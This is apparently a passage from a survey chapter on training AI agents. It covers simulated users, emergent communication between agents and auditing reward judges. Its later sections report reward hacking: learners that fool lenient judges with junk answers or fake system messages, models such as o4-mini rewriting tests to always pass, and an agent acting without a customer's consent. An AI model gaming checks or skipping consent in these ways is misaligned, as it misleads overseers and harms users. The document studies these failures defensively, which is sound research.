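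Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of behavior, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people measured against another scored 92.7. Outside the GPT series, a model's general ability poorly predicted how well it imitated a customer.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider gap for an agent based on GPT-5.5, which succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when one of three leading commercial models played the customer, but 63.6% of the time with people. Zhou and colleagues measured the same success rate with people for a GPT-5.2 agent. If the 63.6% comes from their study, the newer agent accounts for some of the gap.

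Even an agent that hasn't learned any of the simulator's quirks can therefore look better in testing than it is, because the simulated customers are easy to deal with. An agent trained with them also gets little practice with vague or impatient customers.

### Simulators that learn from people

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether more realistic simulated users make better teachers. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user. One user was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on people's messages from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

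In the human test, 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and picked the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulated user won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, which is not a detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing user.

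Cross-evaluation gave the same ranking, but this time it understated the problem. On a 100-point scale, the role-play-trained assistant scored 20 points above the untrained one with its own training partner and 12 points above it with the fine-tuned user, but showed no gain with people. Part of this difference between simulator and human results may come from the grading, because the same LLM judges supplied both the training reward and the simulator scores. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user gained about as much with the role-playing user (20 points) as with its own (22).

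On a benchmark of real requests, replacing the 14-billion-parameter model that role-played the user with a newer 32-billion-parameter one did not significantly improve the trained assistant. When the simulated user was a fine-tuned model, however, increasing its size from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained assistant from 68.4% to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person.

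MIMESIS extends this approach to agents that use tools. Phan and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter simulated user on human conversations, including people's own explanations of why they sent a message. They also rewarded it for 13 behaviors common among real users, such as holding back a requirement or failing to answer a clarifying question. They then froze this simulated user and trained one agent with it and another with GPT-5.5 as the user.

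They tested both agents in eight environments with nine user models that were new to both. The agent from MIMESIS scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with each user model and averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for the other agent. A further method, which turned the simulator's private reactions into coaching notes during training, raised the average to 31.1. Because the gain appeared with all nine user models, it is unlikely to depend on a single favorable one. But all nine are programs, and the human test by Suh and colleagues shows that a gain with unfamiliar simulators can disappear with people.

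Fine-tuning on human data does not guarantee a good simulator for every task. UserLM-8B, which was also trained on data from WildChat users, scored only 62.0 on the index that Zhou and colleagues used. It sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to its limited ability to follow complex role-playing instructions. Recordings of ordinary chatbot use may also be poor training data for a simulated airline customer.

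### Practice with customers who leave things out

If real users give less information than simulated ones, an obvious remedy is to make the simulated user less informative. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, tested this in October 2026 with Qwen3.5 models on τ²-bench retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks. After the opening message, they gave each sentence in the user's replies up to a 40% chance of being replaced with a marker for inaudible speech. The simulated user was still shown its full messages, so, like a customer on a bad phone line, it had no indication of what the learner had missed.

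The table gives success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model, with either clear replies or replies that lost 40% of their sentences.

| Trained with | τ²-bench, clear | τ²-bench, 40% lost | ToolWOZ, clear | ToolWOZ, 40% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 40% lost | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| A mixture of loss rates | 51.0% | 43.1% | 86.1% | 77.8% |
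| A loss rate that rises during training | 52.9% | 42.2% | 86.5% | 75.4% |

The mixture looks slightly better in the columns with lost sentences, but three runs of a single configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points. With the degraded user, no schedule beat training with clear replies by more than this kind of variation. For the 2-billion-parameter model on ToolWOZ, the mixture and the rising loss rate also lowered scores with clear replies by 9 to 11 points.

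Getting the learner to ask more questions did not help either. A prompt that warned of incomplete replies made it ask five times as often after a loss, but changed success by less than two points. The learner had difficulty knowing which missing detail mattered. Standard GRPO teaches this poorly because it gives every turn in a conversation the same advantage, whether the learner asked for the missing date or repeated a failed search.

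Bao and colleagues therefore changed the training method so that, before each action, the learner writes a hidden note of what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. Training then compares turns that have matching notes but come from different attempts. On ToolWOZ with 40% of sentences lost, the new method raised success from 72.0% to 76.8% for the smaller model and from 74.8% to 81.5% for the larger one. The larger model reached 80.8% even when the new method used only clear replies in training, so most of its gain came from the method rather than from practice with degraded users.

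These results are compatible with those on temperature and fine-tuned users. A higher temperature varies the wording but keeps the needed information, and fine-tuning on human conversations changes many of the simulated user's habits at once. Deleting random sentences, by contrast, removes facts that the reward depends on. It also leaves a visible marker that is absent when people forget to mention something.

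The study also found that training with clear replies made the 4-billion-parameter model more likely to act without seeing the customer's consent. When the customer's "yes" was among the lost sentences, the model went ahead anyway in 18% of cases before training and 78% after. The success rate doesn't reveal this shortcut because the τ²-bench grader checks only the final database and gives no credit for asking for consent by itself. The shortcut does no harm when the simulated customer is cooperative, but a real customer may have said no.

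### Choices for someone building a simulated user

Temperature is the easiest thing to change. The LOGIGEN result favors a value near 1 over one near 0 for training, though it comes from a single comparison. The higher temperature will probably lower the training reward, but that is not a sign of worse learning.

Detecting whether a learner has overfitted to one simulated user requires testing it with at least one other model. If that second model's score is to serve as the final test, the model should come from a different family and play no part in training, including the choice of settings. A larger version of the same model is not reliably a better simulated user. In an exploratory test by Bao and colleagues, learners trained with a 20-billion- and a 120-billion-parameter user each did better with the user they had trained with after four passes through the data. After eight passes the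 pattern was gone, and all the differences were within the noise. Small cross-evaluations need repeated runs to show whether a pattern is real. Freezing the simulator, as Phan and colleagues did, also prevents it from developing a private code with the learner.

Personas help if someone checks them against human behavior. Suh and colleagues added random persona descriptions and real opening messages to the role-play setup. This raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained assistant from 55.4% to 61.3%, but training with the fine-tuned simulated user gave 68.4%. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their findings, some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

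*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes an automatic search for personas. A language model repeatedly edits a program that writes them, and a classifier scores how human the resulting conversations look. Because the search could produce personas that fool the classifier, a second score measures how well they cover the range of behavior in real conversations. Annotators judged the resulting simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, and agents fine-tuned with them had 23% higher task success with live users than the default baselines. This is the most promising use of personas so far for developers who don't have enough conversations to fine-tune a simulator.

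Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases. At a success rate near 60%, 100 conversations give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points and 250 give about 6, so a small check with people can detect a collapse in performance but cannot rank two similar learners. If the builder also uses human conversations to improve the simulator, the check must use separate ones.

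People should also rate the outcome themselves. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged that 70.6% of the conversations the automatic grader had failed were successes, and that 33% of those it had passed were failures or only partial successes.

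## Training agents that must communicate with each other

A developer can keep a simulated user fixed while an agent trains with it, but two agents that have to invent a language together must both keep learning, and each is the other's automated teacher. The regularity they learn to exploit is the code they settle on, and they may get no reward for using it with any other partner.

Researchers study how agents learn to communicate by using *signaling games*, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. A sender sees an object and sends a symbol. A receiver sees only the symbol and guesses the object, and both earn a reward if the guess is right. Suppose the objects are a cup, a key and a shoe, and the symbols are A, B and C. A perfect code gives each object its own symbol, which leaves three choices for the cup, two for the key and one for the shoe, or 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 codes. All six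 earn the full reward, so which one a pair learns depends on chance.

Suppose two pairs train separately, each code is equally likely, and the sender from one pair then plays with the receiver from the other. Their codes agree on all three objects in one case out of six, on one object in three cases, and on none in two. The expected success rate is therefore (1 × 3 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0) ÷ (6 × 3) = 1/3, the same as for a receiver that guesses blindly. With *n* objects and *n* symbols, it is 1/*n*.

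When two agents develop a private code, they are fitting themselves to each other's habits, which is called *co-adaptation*. This does no harm if the two agents will only ever work together, but it causes problems when one of them has to work with a newcomer, such as a person or another company's system.

### Success with partners and with strangers

Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, trained five pairs of agents separately to communicate five meanings with ten signals. The agents succeeded 97% of the time with their training partners and 15% of the time with agents they had not trained with. A receiver with an unfamiliar partner would have done much better by ignoring the signals and always guessing the most common meaning, which came up 44% of the time. They also trained simulated robot arms to signal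 ten meanings by moving their joints. These agents also came close to perfect success with their training partners but failed with unfamiliar ones.

Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, showed that the training loss in such games has two parts:

loss = uncertainty left by the message + average distance between the actual listener and the best possible one

The first part, the *information loss*, is the uncertainty about the object that would remain even for a listener that knew the sender's code perfectly. It is zero if every message refers to only one object. The second part, the *co-adaptation loss*, measures how far the actual listener's guesses are from those of that ideal listener. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.)

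If the code is unambiguous, the whole loss comes from the second part and equals −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the listener gives to the right object. A training partner with *q* = 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, while a stranger with *q* = 0.05 has a loss of 3.0. The sender's messages are equally informative in both cases, so measuring only how much information they carry would not reveal the problem.

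Rita and colleagues used this split to study new objects rather than new partners. Their objects had six attributes with ten possible values each, and the agents trained on 4,000 of the million possible combinations. The information loss soon approached zero for both familiar and new objects. The co-adaptation loss kept falling for the training objects but rose for new ones, a clear sign of overfitting. Yet removing the co-adaptation loss from the sender's objective lowered success on new objects by about 15 percentage points. The sender benefits from having to adapt to a listener, as long as that listener has not memorized the training examples.

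### Earning the reward without sharing a meaning

Agents can earn every reward while using the same signal in opposite ways. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) had agents take turns as sender and receiver in separate rooms. The sender saw a red or green light and sent a signal, and the receiver opened or closed a switch. Each color had one correct action, but the agents did not know which, and the sender never saw what the receiver did.

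Suppose red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it, and two agents use the signal "ba" like this:

| Agent | Sends "ba" when the light is | On receiving "ba" |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | red | closes the switch |
| Ben | green | opens the switch |

When Ann sends "ba" for red, Ben correctly opens the switch. When Ben sends "ba" for green, Ann correctly closes it. Yet each would respond wrongly to its own signal, because Ann would close the switch for red and Ben would open it for green. Kondylidis and colleagues counted the sender's intent as met only if the sender would have responded to the signal as the receiver did.

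Over 1,000 runs, pairs learned to earn the full reward but met the sender's intent only 49% of the time. In about 40% of the runs they almost always met it, and in another 40% they almost never did. When an untrained third agent joined, the groups still averaged only 80% of the maximum reward after 10,000 more rounds. Groups that began with three agents, all of which interacted, met the sender's intent 98% of the time and adapted easily to a fourth.

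A short argument shows why a third agent helps when there are two signals. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat all succeed with one another. Ann and Ben must both send signals the way Cat reads them, so Ann and Ben send alike. Ann must also read signals the way Ben sends them, so Ann reads its own signals correctly. The same holds for the other two. This argument requires Ann and Ben to interact, and groups failed when the researchers kept two of the three agents apart. The sender's intent was met only half the time in these groups, and they reached 71% of the maximum reward after the researchers lifted the restriction.

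A more complex game produced the same failure. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) placed two agents on a small grid, where they had to pick up the more valuable of two items together, though each could see the value of only one. Trained pairs succeeded 98.7% of the time, but an agent paired with a copy of itself succeeded only 6.5% of the time. Training in a group of three raised success with a copy to 94.4%. For pairs, adding *self-play*, in which an agent also trains with itself, raised it to 96.8%. Pairing an agent with its own copy is an easy test for this failure. Passing it does not show that the agent can work with agents from other pairs, which may have a consistent code of their own.

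Larger vocabularies leave more room for private codes. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026), groups of ten agents had 100 symbols for picking out one image among several. Some groups had five permanent speakers and five permanent listeners. By the time these groups reached 95% success, two speakers chose the same symbol for the same scene only 16% of the time, because the listeners had learned each speaker's private code. In groups where every agent both spoke and listened, and listeners also learned to imitate speakers, two speakers chose the same symbol 74% of the time.

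Most of this effect came from alternating roles. After two million interactions, agreement was 14% with fixed roles, 19% with fixed roles and imitation, 68% with alternating roles, and 83% with alternating roles and imitation. Unlike a permanent listener, a listener that will later have to speak benefits from developing a common code by reusing what has worked.

### Replacing the listener

A speaker that keeps getting new listeners earns more reward if its code is quick to learn. Li and Bowling (2019) tested this in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* with 32 objects, each with one of eight colors and one of four shapes. The speaker described an object with two symbols, and the listener had to pick it out from five candidates. One group of speakers trained with a single listener for 300,000 steps. Another group got a new, untrained listener every 6,000 steps,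 50 in all.

Both groups reached about 97% success with their current listeners, but new listeners learned the second group's codes faster. These codes became easier to learn as training went on, while the first group's became harder. The second group's codes were also more regular. The researchers measured how closely similarity between objects matched similarity between messages, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.59 for the second group, with replacement, and 0.51 for the first, without it.

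Having more listeners did not provide the same benefit as replacing them. When the speaker had ten listeners and the researchers replaced them one at a time, its codes were harder to learn than when it had a single listener that they replaced, and the regularity score stayed near 0.56. Replacing all ten at once brought the score back to 0.59. One likely reason is that a single newcomer among ten affects only a tenth of the speaker's reward, so the speaker can mostly keep using the same codes.

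Rita and colleagues went further and started a new listener after every update of the speaker, training each one only until it stopped improving on a separate set of objects. A fresh listener's accuracy on new objects averaged 0.95, compared with 0.58 under ordinary continuous training. This method takes a lot of computation, but common methods against overfitting achieved part of the gain with little extra computation. The best combination, which penalized large weights in the listener and removed a normalization step, reached 0.87. Applying such methods to the speaker did not help in the same way.

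These defenses produce a code that strangers can learn quickly but still have to learn. In Li and Bowling's game, a perfectly regular code can assign the eight symbols to colors in 40,320 ways and to shapes in 1,680 ways, and it can put either the color or the shape first. That makes about 135 million perfectly regular codes, so two speakers with such codes would almost never have the same one.

### Training in populations

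Training many agents together can give them a common code. Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents with alternating roles and imitation. As the population grew, agreement on symbols stayed between 91% and 92%, while success fell from 99.0% to 95.9%. In a separate experiment, a newcomer needed about 10,000 interactions to learn to understand a population that had trained without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 for one that had trained with strong imitation.

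The evidence on population size is mixed. Chaabouni and colleagues ran experiments with up to 100 agents in 2022. According to *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022), they found no systematic advantage of larger populations for generalization or ease of learning, whereas Tieleman and colleagues had found one in 2019. Fixed roles may explain the null result, because each agent in the 2022 experiments could only speak or only listen. If so, adding agents would mostly have given the listeners more private codes to learn.

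How well agents communicate also depends on which partners they train with. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues arranged 15 agents in a ring and trained each one with itself and its two neighbors. Agents could also work with partners they had not trained with, but they were less successful the farther apart they were on the ring, much as people find nearby dialects easier to follow than distant ones.

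A code shared within one population of agents is not much help in communicating with agents from another. Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, argue that a fixed population loses its variety. Its agents differ at first because they start from different random settings, but with enough training they adapt to one another and develop the same arbitrary habits, so a learner no longer gets practice with unfamiliar partners.

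Their alternative is a population that grows during training:

1. A listener trains with all the speakers collected so far. The training aims for a starting point from which it can adapt quickly to any of them.
2. The newest speaker trains with this improved listener and so changes its behavior.
3. The changed speaker studies a small set of human descriptions, to keep its language close to English, and joins the collection.

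The same steps, with the roles reversed, produce a speaker that can adapt to many listeners. In a game with ten images, the listener's success varied more from speaker to speaker as the collection of speakers grew, which suggests the speakers were becoming more diverse. Gupta and colleagues repeated the training five times and mixed speakers and listeners from different runs. Success barely fell. Agents from an earlier method with a fixed population did well with their own partners but unevenly with others. The new agents also did better than those from the other methods in games with people.

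This success is partly due to the 5,000 human descriptions in English that all the runs used, which meant that agents from different runs already shared most of a language. The experiment shows that a growing population helps agents keep to a shared language, but it doesn't show that a growing population would lead separate groups to invent the same one.

### Changing the code in every conversation

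A builder can train agents who have not met before to set up a shared code when they meet. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) describes a game that gives them time to do this. In each episode, both agents first see three items one after another, and the sender attaches a symbol to each. The sender then sees one of the items in private and sends a symbol, and the receiver has to name the item.

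Agents could solve this game by learning from the demonstrations, but without further measures they memorized one code during training and ignored the demonstrations. They succeeded every time in self-play, but only 39% of the time with partners they had not trained with, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

The first remedy was *channel permutation*. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random relabeling of the five symbols and applies it to every symbol the sender transmits. If the sender always uses A for the first item, the receiver may get D throughout one episode and B throughout the next. This makes a memorized code useless to the receiver, but the demonstrations remain reliable because the relabeling stays the same within an episode. Success with strangers rose to 96%.

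The second remedy, *message mutation*, sometimes replaces a single symbol on its way to the receiver. The sender then has to notice which symbol arrived and use that one later. With a 30% chance of replacement, agents succeeded with unfamiliar partners 98% of the time. When the program replaced every symbol, success dropped to 49%, because the code came from the random replacements and the senders never learned to give each item a distinct symbol.

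Agents learn different skills from permutation and mutation. Under permutation, only the receiver has to adapt, because the sender can use the same code in every episode. Cope and Schoots tested this by imposing random codes during the demonstrations and measuring how well senders followed them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Senders trained with permutation scored 0, and those trained with 30% mutation scored 0.85. An agent that must adopt someone else's code therefore needs to be trained with something like mutation.

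Permutation is easier to add to an existing task because the builder does not have to specify where in a conversation the agents set up their code. Mutation needed extra training signals that rewarded the agents for following the code from the demonstrations, but permutation took longer to train and needed more tuning. Both results come from a very small game, with only six agents for permutation and three for each level of mutation. The method also depends on the demonstrations, since permuting all the symbols without them would make every message meaningless.

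### Avoiding choices that a stranger cannot predict

Strangers who have had no time to set up a code can sometimes coordinate by using a feature of the task itself. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with ten levers. Two people who cannot communicate each pull one, and they earn points only if they pick the same lever. Nine levers pay 1 point and one pays 0.9. An agent that trains with itself settles on one of the 1-point levers. A stranger trained the same way picks the same lever one time in nine, so the pair averages 0.11 points. Two strangers who both choose the 0.9-point lever earn 0.9 every time.

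*Other-Play* finds such solutions by training an agent with a relabeled version of itself. The builder first lists the *symmetries* of the task, which are the relabelings that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. Training then looks for the behavior that maximizes

average over all symmetries of the reward from (agent, relabeled partner)

In the lever game, the nine 1-point levers are interchangeable, so the partner's choice among them is random. Relabeling doesn't affect the 0.9-point lever, so the agent learns to pull it.

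In the game with the cup, the key and the shoe, Other-Play cannot help if the symbols differ only in name, because every relabeling is then a symmetry and no behavior does better than one in three on average. Strangers need a difference that both of them can see. Bullard and colleagues gave each of their ten signals a different energy requirement. Because some meanings came up more often than others, there was now one best code, which used the signal requiring the least energy for the most common meaning, the one requiring the next least for the second most common, and so on. Success with strangers rose from 15% to 58%.

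That is still far from perfect, because many pairs settled on codes that used little energy but were not in exactly the right order. With the robot arms, observers also often failed to find the differences in energy among the irrelevant detail of the full movement. An observer trained by watching other arms picked the right one of ten meanings 55% to 61% of the time when it received only the energy of each movement. When it saw the full movement, it usually did no better than always naming the most common meaning, which would have been right 34% of the time.

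Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and must play cards of each color in order. They can give a limited number of hints about color or rank. Swapping the colors leaves the game unchanged, so the researchers used the 120 possible color relabelings as symmetries. They trained 12 agents with each method and paired them with one another, a form of cross-evaluation called *cross-play*.

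| Training method | Score with itself | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play scores are nearly identical and don't indicate how well an agent will do with strangers. The card-prediction task, in which agents also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable, helped even more than Other-Play. Hu and colleagues suggest that it led agents to rely on what the hints literally revealed. Neither method noticeably lowered self-play scores.

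Training a population also looked good by this measure. Two separate groups of four agents scored 23.4 within each group and about 20 across groups. But the groups used color hints differently, and scores across groups stayed high mainly because the agents seldom gave such hints. The two groups' settings were also more alike than those of the agents in the table, so the figures are not directly comparable.

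Other-Play removes only the arbitrary choices that the builder has listed. One Hanabi agent used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card." Swapping the colors does not change what the hint means, so the agent could keep this secret convention. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that the problem is general. Several incompatible behaviors can be equally good by Other-Play's measure, and separate training runs may settle on different ones. They added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the result is optimal for the formal problem. But the rule is also an arbitrary convention that all the builders must share in advance, which this line of work was trying to avoid. They concluded that the formal problem does not capture the real one.

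Playing with people who know nothing about an agent's training is a harder test. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an agent trained by all three methods and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with other agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so a builder who had tested it only with those agents would have expected it to score far higher with people than it did.

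## Auditing the teacher before training

A judge may accept many kinds of wrong answer, and its builder rarely has time to fix them all. Before training starts, the builder can rank them by exposure, the measure Lyu and colleagues use.

### Ranking flaws by exposure

The audit has four steps:

1. List the kinds of wrong answer that the judge might accept. Lyu and colleagues used 14 kinds from earlier studies, including lone symbols, random characters, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, and text posing as a system message.
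2. Submit an example of each kind to the judge on several hundred problems, using the training prompt, and record how often the judge accepts it. This gives the false-positive rate for that kind.
3. Let the starting learner answer problems like those in training and count how often each kind turns up. This share is the learner's *propensity*. The researchers collected 16 answers to each of 250 problems, or 4,000 in all, about 5% of the answers in one training run.
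4. Multiply the two figures by *N*, the number of answers the learner gives in each training step:

exposure = *N* × propensity × false-positive rate

The result is the number of rewards a pattern can expect to earn per step when training starts. In these experiments *N* was 256, from 32 problems with eight answers each. Here is an illustrative case with two patterns:

| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure |
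|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim of authority | 2% | 61% | 3.1 |
| An unsupported claim that the answer is correct | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |

The learner will probably exploit the claim of authority first, because it earns rewards almost three times as fast as the unsupported claim. But a builder who tested only the judge would fix the unsupported claim first.

The examples should match what the learner writes, because the judge's acceptance of a particular string differed from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points. A sample of 4,000 answers is large enough to rule out most patterns. If a pattern never appears in it, its propensity is below 0.075% with 95% confidence, and its exposure is at most 0.19 even if the judge always accepts it. The audits for the whole study took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

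### How well exposure predicted exploitation

Lyu and colleagues varied the models' propensity to show each pattern independently of the judge. They planted each pattern in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the preliminary training examples, rotating these percentages across three starting models. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong answers that showed it and got past the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

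In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the learner first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest propensity in only two of the 12 runs, and in five it had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate.

Six more runs were a harder test, because the researchers recorded their predictions before training. They planted only two patterns in each run, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs in which the pattern with the higher exposure was lower on one of exposure's two factors. In all six runs, the learner exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first. Exploitation always began within the predicted range of steps, although the ranges were wide. In one run, the predicted range was steps 44 to 153, and exploitation began at step 60.

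How soon the learner exploits a pattern depends on how quickly rewards for it accumulate. In the main runs, the learner had received between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern by the time it was exploiting that pattern, so when rewards came twice as fast, exploitation took about half as many steps to develop.

The researchers also repeated four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate alone predicted it in none. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the learner exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the learner had originally exploited first, and it exploited a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. Fixing one flaw therefore delays exploitation only slightly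 unless the builder also fixes the flaws ranked below it.

Exposure predicts less reliably which pattern the learner will exploit after the first. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the learner had switched from the first pattern to the other by step 300, although the other pattern's exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46. In the main runs, the learner never exploited a pattern with a starting exposure below 1.92, so a builder who used 1.92 as a safety threshold would have judged all three of these later patterns safe.

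Every pattern that took over later had a higher pass rate with the judge than the first one. Once most answers in a group show the same pattern, the group's average reward approaches that pattern's pass rate, and only a pattern with a higher pass rate is still reinforced. A pattern that the judge almost always accepts is therefore worth fixing even at modest exposure, provided the learner sometimes produces it.

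### Why exploitation happened on hard problems

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, where GRPO gives an accepted junk answer the largest advantage. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − *q*) ÷ (8*q*))

The 7 and the 8 come from estimating the standard deviation from eight answers. The advantage is about 1.9 at *q* = 0.2 and about 0.7 at *q* = 0.64. These values of *q* are typical of the experiment, because early in training the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. Each junk answer that passed on a hard problem therefore pushed the learner about 2.6 times as strongly as one that passed on an easy problem. The judges accepted 14.7% of junk answers on both sets, so they were no more lenient on hard problems.

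A junk answer also lowers its own chances each time the judge rejects it. On average, a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the learner's other answers:

expected gain per answer = propensity × (false-positive rate − *q*) ÷ √(*q*(1 − *q*))

By the table's figures, the claim of authority gains 0.02 per answer on hard problems but loses slightly on easy ones, because its pass rate there is 61%, compared with 64% for all answers. This score separated exploited patterns from the rest somewhat better than exposure did. It ranked a random exploited pattern above a random unexploited one 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. Computing the score takes only one more number, the judge's acceptance rate for the starting learner's answers, which the builder can get from the samples already collected.

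The formula also helps explain the one wrong prediction after blocking. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely more often than the learner's answers as a whole (26%), so training would have done little to make the pattern more common. But the refined score did not predict the right winner in that run either.

The hard and easy problems came from partly different collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast, but evidence from programming also suggests that difficulty matters. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on coding problems with a loophole in the tests and found that hacking began sooner when the problems went from easy to hard than in many other orders. They suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions compete with a trick the model has already found.

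### Bad habits from earlier training data

A learner's tendencies depend on what it has already trained on. Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's solutions that pass an automatic check. If the check has a loophole, solutions that exploit it stay in the data.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The learner received one file with the problem and another with the test, and could change both. The teacher's score depended on whether the solution passed the test, while the reference score depended on whether the answer solved the original problem. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, of which 15,599 passed the test. About 1.2% of those passed through cheating, for example because o4-mini had made the test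 always return a pass.

Without this fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned models that had not cheated and repeated the reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended up cheating more than 96% of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated, so the same data can affect models very differently.

The researchers also kept the dataset at 2,000 examples and varied the share of cheating solutions. Three smaller models all began to cheat later when that share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%.

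The examples also influenced how the model cheated. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test, whereas a smaller model that learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone changed the target number to one it could reach. An audit should therefore include any kind of cheating that appears in the fine-tuning data. The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a monitoring model classified 3% of the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions as cheating, compared with 38% after both stages of training.

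When the cheating solutions were removed before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated during reinforcement learning and truly solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other remedy tested. This filtering needs a reliable reference score only once, for a fixed set of examples, so it can be practical even when running the same check at every training step would be impractical.

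### Searching for unknown flaws

An exposure audit covers only the patterns on its list. *Fuzzing* can extend the list. This software testing method feeds a program many altered inputs and looks for those it handles wrongly. Ray (2026) applied it to graders in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*. The fuzzer alters answers in set ways, such as changing a value or adding a contradiction, and submits each one to a lenient and a strict version of the same grader. Wrong answers that only the lenient version accepts suggest that it is missing checks.

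One of Ray's graders checked *tool calls*, the structured requests a model sends to other software, for example to schedule a meeting. The table shows how many of 500 wrong calls the grader accepted as Ray added checks.

| Check added | Wrong calls still accepted |
|---|---|
| The required fields are present. | 437 |
| The call names the right tool. | 374 |
| The values are right. | 187 |
| There are no extra fields. | 124 |
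| No field appears twice. | 62 |
| The output contains nothing except the call. | 0 |

Checking the values helped most. Each check's result depends partly on the order of the checks, because it counts only the errors that earlier checks missed.

Ray also tested existing tools. The mathematics checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. All ten contained the right value but did not give it as the final answer. A stricter checker rejected all ten and still accepted all 40 right answers. A validator for tool calls rejected all 80 wrong calls, but only because it could not read any of them. A test set should therefore include right answers too, and the builder should count unreadable answers separately.

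Ray planted the bugs in the lenient graders and wrote the strict versions to catch them, so the strict versions' perfect results are not evidence that they would catch bugs nobody anticipated. Ray also didn't train any language models in the study. Fuzzing shows what a grader accepts, but the builder still has to sample the learner to estimate exposure.

A language model can search more freely than a program limited to a fixed set of alterations. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude models to write wrong fixes that would pass the tests of 49 real software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 tasks (22%), and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28 or 29 in each of three attempts (58% on average). A stronger learner may therefore find exploits that an audit with a weaker model missed.

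When Sonnet 5.5 could not see part of the known correct fix, 28 of its 91 "exploits" that passed the tests turned out to be that fix. To check whether the other passing fixes were wrong, Rajan ran them alongside the correct one and looked for differences in behavior.

Repairs to the teacher need auditing too. Of the new tests that a language model wrote to block the exploits, 61.9% also rejected the correct fix, so using them in training would have penalized correct answers. A builder can catch this by running each new test on a known correct solution and on the exploit it should block.

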